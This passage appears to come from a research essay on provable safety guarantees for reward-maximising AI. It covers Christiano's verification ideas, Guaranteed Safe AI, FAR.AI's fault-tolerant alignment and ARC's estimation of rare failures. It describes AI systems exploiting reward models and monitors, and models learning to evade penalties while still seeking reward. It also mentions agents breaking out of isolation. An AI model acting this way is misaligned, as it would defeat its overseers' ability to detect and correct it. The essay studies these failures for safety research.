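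The essay acknowledges that nobody has a general way to identify which physical parts of a system count as the reward channel, and that its argument doesn't cover a system that rewrites itself or builds a successor. It also acknowledges that the argument doesn't address the gap between the proxy and the true reward. The boat that circled in the lagoon, for example, didn't tamper with its score, since the game awarded those points.

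## What a theory of achievable guarantees must establish

To prove a classifier robust, someone has to state the correct behaviour, limit what the attacker can do, and train a network that a verifier can analyse. Designers of a system that maximises a reward usually start without any of these. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, explained in 2018 why he still thought worst-case guarantees might be possible for such systems. In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, Shah (2019) summarised Christiano's argument and disputed much of it.

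### Malign failures and easy properties

Christiano separates benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets an unfamiliar situation and behaves erratically, or does what an outside attacker wants. In a malign failure, the system stays competent but works towards a goal its designers did not intend. He doubts that designers can or need to eliminate every benign failure, so a guarantee would only have to exclude malign ones.

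The distinction is less clear for a system that predicts what people want and then searches every strategy for the one that best fits the prediction. If the prediction is slightly wrong, this mistake leads the system to competently pursue the wrong goal, which is also the problem with proxy rewards. Christiano hoped that corrigible systems, which accept correction from their overseers, would keep the two kinds of failure separate, but he called this hope highly speculative.

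He sees two obstacles to verification. The first is complexity, because interesting models are extremely hard to verify, and the second is specification, because it is unclear what to verify. He is fairly hopeful about complexity, provided that developers train the model to be verifiable and the property is "easy", meaning that the model satisfies it with slack. In the two-input example, raising the constant from 2.5 to 3.1 added enough slack for the first linear bound to prove robustness without any splits. The faster proofs for the robustly trained navigation controller also support his view, though only for small networks.

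He thought specification was more likely to be a fatal problem. He suggested training a slow, reliable model of the overseer and using it as the specification for a faster model. He also suggested building a strong overseer from many copies of a weaker one that designers already trust, and using verification to carry that trust from each stage to the next. Designers would still need a trusted model for the first stage, perhaps one that handles only a narrow range of questions.

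Shah thought the specification problem ruled out verification unless researchers combined it with other methods. He also objected to using an overseer as the specification, because verifiers usually assume unlimited fast access to the specification, an overseer is slow, and someone still has to extend the overseer's judgements to every possible input. Christiano answered that if the specification takes somewhat more resources to evaluate than the model, verification should take only somewhat more resources. Shah suspected that a worst-case guarantee takes orders of magnitude more queries than training does. Christiano replied that verification might add little to the total resources needed if the property is easy and the task uses almost all of the model's capacity, and Shah agreed that the resources needed were not a clear obstruction.

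Later results suggest that Christiano's first answer was too optimistic. To compare a model with a specification network, a verifier has to bound both at once. Verifying global robustness requires something similar, and global verifiers handle much smaller networks than local verifiers do. This is partly because they cover a larger region of inputs, but a proof about an overseer model would have to cover a large region too.

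### Proof as a search by a stronger adversary

Searching for failures one at a time soon becomes too slow. Suppose, as in Christiano's illustration, that the $N$th failure takes $2^N$ seconds to find. A tester would then find 23 failures in a year, and only ten more with a thousand times as much computation.

The crudest way to prove that no failure exists is to check every input. Christiano describes verification as a way to shorten this process by giving an imaginary attacker extra powers. If this attacker can't cause a failure, no real one can. In the two-input example, the triangle relaxation lets the attacker set both hidden units to 1.5 at the point $(1, 0)$, where their true values are 1. With the constant 3.1, the attacker still can't push the margin below 0.1, which proves the property.

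This view led Christiano to propose verification without a written specification. If a person or an AI system can recognise catastrophic behaviour when shown it, researchers could extend this checker to cover the imaginary attacker's moves, then train the system being verified until the attacker finds no such behaviour. This is difficult because the checker would have to judge internal states that no real input produces. Christiano expected the result to have a subtle statistical meaning rather than be a traditional certificate. Shah wrote that he did not understand the specific method.

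### Six requirements

These arguments, together with the earlier results, imply that a theory for reward-maximising systems has to supply six things:

- a property that designers can state
- a limit on the adversary, including the system's own optimisation
- a policy that meets the property at a tolerable cost
- a feasible way to learn that policy
- a certificate that someone else can check
- a reason to expect the certificate to stay valid over time

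The closest existing results for the property are specifications like those for the collision-avoidance networks. Nobody has a comparable formula for avoiding catastrophe in an open-ended job. But the property may not have to capture everything people want. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* adopts Christiano's idea that a model is good enough if it always behaves "acceptably" and earns a high average reward, and that requiring acceptability should not make training much harder. For a self-driving car, acceptability might mean never crashing, even if someone can trick the car into circling the block.

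The property must also account for the system's choices. Shah points out that some environments produce a catastrophe whatever the system does, so if the environment is unrestricted, no system can satisfy a property that concerns outcomes alone. UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* proposes investigating whether a system could learn lower and upper bounds on the true reward that are tight enough to rule out catastrophic actions, which is a weaker target than knowing the true reward itself.

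A limit on the adversary is easy to specify for pixel changes, and quantilizers provide one for optimisation. Designers still lack a limit that covers long runs and lets the system do something new. They also need to know how much harm is possible within that limit. UK AISI asks for bounds that connect an adversary's influence to the severity of the failure, which could range from a typo in a patient's discharge note to a hundredfold overdose.

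Whether a suitable policy exists depends on the task. A robust classifier exists when the classes are far enough apart, but the hackability theorem shows that almost no proxy is safe over the set of all policies. Irreversible mistakes are another problem. Suppose one of two identical buttons gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and the other destroys the machine. A system that doesn't know which is which must either risk destroying the machine or give up the reward forever. UK AISI asks for an algorithm whose average loss still shrinks towards zero when such traps exist. As the example shows, any such algorithm needs some advance information about the traps, or a safe way to get it. Nobody has bounded how much performance a safe policy must give up on natural tasks.

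On learning, Hanneke and Shaeiri's theorem bounds the number of examples, and Lange and colleagues' algorithm runs in polynomial time on Gaussian inputs. Both assume that the data distribution stays fixed, but a policy changes its own data as it improves, because its actions determine which situations it meets. Guarantees for supervising advanced systems also tend to allow some failures. UK AISI describes a form of debate between AI systems that achieves a property such as honesty in a share $1-\varepsilon$ of cases. If failures are independent, the chance of at least one in $N$ decisions is

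$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)^N,$$

which is 63% for a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million decisions. UK AISI therefore asks whether designers can restrict what a system is able to do in the remaining cases.

Checkable certificates already exist for small networks, as the three-line proof for the two-input example shows. For large networks, the closest attempts at short proofs are the compact proofs of simple transformers, but the unexplained parts of the weights make the proven bounds looser.

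Barrier functions give guarantees that hold over time, but they require known equations and a fixed controller, whereas developers keep changing a deployed model's weights. If the margin is $2.5 - c(h_1 + h_2)$, a proof for $c = 1$ no longer applies after fine-tuning raises $c$ to 1.3, and the smallest margin becomes −0.1. UK AISI asks how quickly models forget safety constraints during continued fine-tuning, and whether anyone can bound the rate.

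A theory of achievable guarantees must meet all of these requirements together. Researchers can't simply combine the existing results into one guarantee, because those results rely on different assumptions, such as Gaussian inputs, known equations or a trusted set of demonstrations.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues proposed the most ambitious use of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable certificate that the system meets the specification in that world model. Proofs based on barrier functions already have this form, with the equations of motion as the world model and the set of unsafe states giving the specification.

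With this approach, nobody may have to verify the large network itself. An untrusted AI system could design a controller or write a program with an accompanying proof, and a small trusted checker would accept or reject the result. Such a proof may be very hard to find, but it is much easier to check. If the world model includes uncertainty, the certificate bounds the probability of harm.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that proofs give strong guarantees only about symbols, while the dangers are physical. He argues that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He also doubts that advances in AI will remove these obstacles in time.

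The single-pendulum controller in the 2026 ARCH-COMP comparison supports part of his case. Whether it is safe depends on how its reaction times are modeled, so a proof about the wrong model would have given false assurance. Still, a world model can allow for its own errors up to a stated limit. Engineers then have to show that the real errors stay within that limit, which tests can support but not prove.

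Dickson's objection is therefore strongest for systems that advise people or design biological experiments, where nobody has a usable world model, and much weaker for software and for machines with well-understood physics. Even there, proofs about neural controllers cover only small networks. AI can already help build the tools, as Vibecheck showed, but Vibecheck relied mostly on known methods, so it is weak evidence against Dickson's doubt about timing.

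### Alignment methods that tolerate faults

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI, assumes that neural networks will stay exploitable. Most plans for aligning a powerful system rely on helper systems, such as a reward model that scores its outputs or a tool that inspects its weights. If the main system can exploit a helper, the plan may fail even though each part seemed to work. The risk is highest when the helper provides the training signal, because training then rewards the main system for exploiting it.

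Superhuman Go programs are the main evidence that greater ability doesn't remove such weaknesses. An opponent that started from random play began to beat an undefended KataGo decisively after 0.3% as much training as KataGo had received. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI, a 45% chance that they solve it afterward, and a 35% chance that they never do. By "solve" it meant only that nobody can practically exploit a system to cause a catastrophe. These estimates are subjective, but they are consistent with Tseng and colleagues' later failure to defend KataGo against new attacks.

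*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* therefore recommends limiting the damage that an exploited helper can do:

- Developers can keep the main system from querying helpers that it doesn't need for training, and keep those helpers' results out of the training signal.
- They can use several independent helpers of different kinds, so that one may raise the alarm when the others fail.
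- They can limit optimisation, for example by imitating people or by using a quantilizer.
- They can periodically return the main system to an earlier checkpoint and retrain it with the current overseer. The overseer then only has to avoid falling for the same attack repeatedly.

The value of extra helpers depends on how independent their errors are. Three helpers that each miss 10% of dangerous behaviours will together miss only 0.1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they all miss the same ones. Attacks often transfer between networks, so three similar networks may give little more protection than one. Isolation can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

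A critic replied that training against a flawed reward model already degrades gracefully. When the policy finds an exploit, people see the bad outputs, label them and retrain the reward model, so the flaw requires more human feedback but doesn't make the method unsafe. A defender of FAR.AI's position largely accepted this for ordinary training on human feedback, where at worst the policy moves from one exploit to the next and is useless but probably not dangerous. But he argued that the extra feedback could grow exponentially instead of linearly, and that the correction fails once outputs become too complex for people to judge.

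The reply is convincing if people can recognise the exploit and undo its effects, but with advanced systems they may be unable to do either. *Returning to ARC*, Christiano's 2026 post about leading the Alignment Research Center again, warns that penalising bad behaviour may produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. Fault-tolerant alignment is so far a set of sensible precautions, with no theorem establishing how many faults a particular design can tolerate.

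### Estimating failures too rare to sample

The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate how often a network will fail catastrophically when nobody can prove that it never will. Random testing can't do this for very rare failures. Suppose a failure requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the failure has a probability of $10^{-18}$, and a tester would need about $10^{18}$ runs to see it once. Someone who understands the network well enough to identify the conditions can measure each separately with a few million runs. But if the conditions always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times higher. The estimate therefore depends on knowing how the parts of the network interact.

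Michael Winer, describing ARC's research plan in his own name, calls an estimator "mechanistic" if it never assumes that unseen behaviour resembles seen behaviour. His example uses the whole numbers up to $2^{30}$, each of which counts as +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 otherwise. Suppose a check of 1,000 of these numbers finds 520 even cases and 480 odd ones. Sampling assumes that the rest are similar and estimates an average of 0.04. The mechanistic estimator assumes that the unchecked numbers average zero and are unrelated to the checked ones, so its estimate is $40/2^{30}$, or about 0.00000004. The true average is close to zero, but mathematicians have not proved that the values are unrelated, so the result is an estimate and not a bound.

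Such assumptions let the estimator treat many small, unexplained contributions as mostly cancelling, which a compact proof can't do. In one of its best results, ARC estimates the average output of a simple layered network on Gaussian inputs by passing statistics of the values, such as means and variances, from layer to layer. This method is more efficient than sampling when averaged over random weights. ARC has also launched a public contest to improve its estimators for random networks.

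Trained networks are harder to analyze than random ones because training adds structure. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, since most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis reveals more than its inputs and outputs. Developers can record the structure during training, but a buyer who receives only the finished weights cannot. Winer writes that ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial example of using structure to improve an estimate. ARC has also spent very little time on real input data or on defining which outcomes count as good. He considers that definition the most neglected part of the plan.

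The final step of the plan is to train the network until its estimated risk is acceptably small. The estimate then becomes another proxy, because training can lower it either by making the network safer or by exploiting the estimator's errors. ARC therefore wants an estimator that stays accurate under this training, but it doesn't yet have one for trained networks.

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano describes the programme as two bets: that every surprising behaviour of a computation has a good explanation, and that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. He thinks the first is very likely true and gives the second less than even odds. He gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes human researchers obsolete. If it is going to fail, he sees a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.
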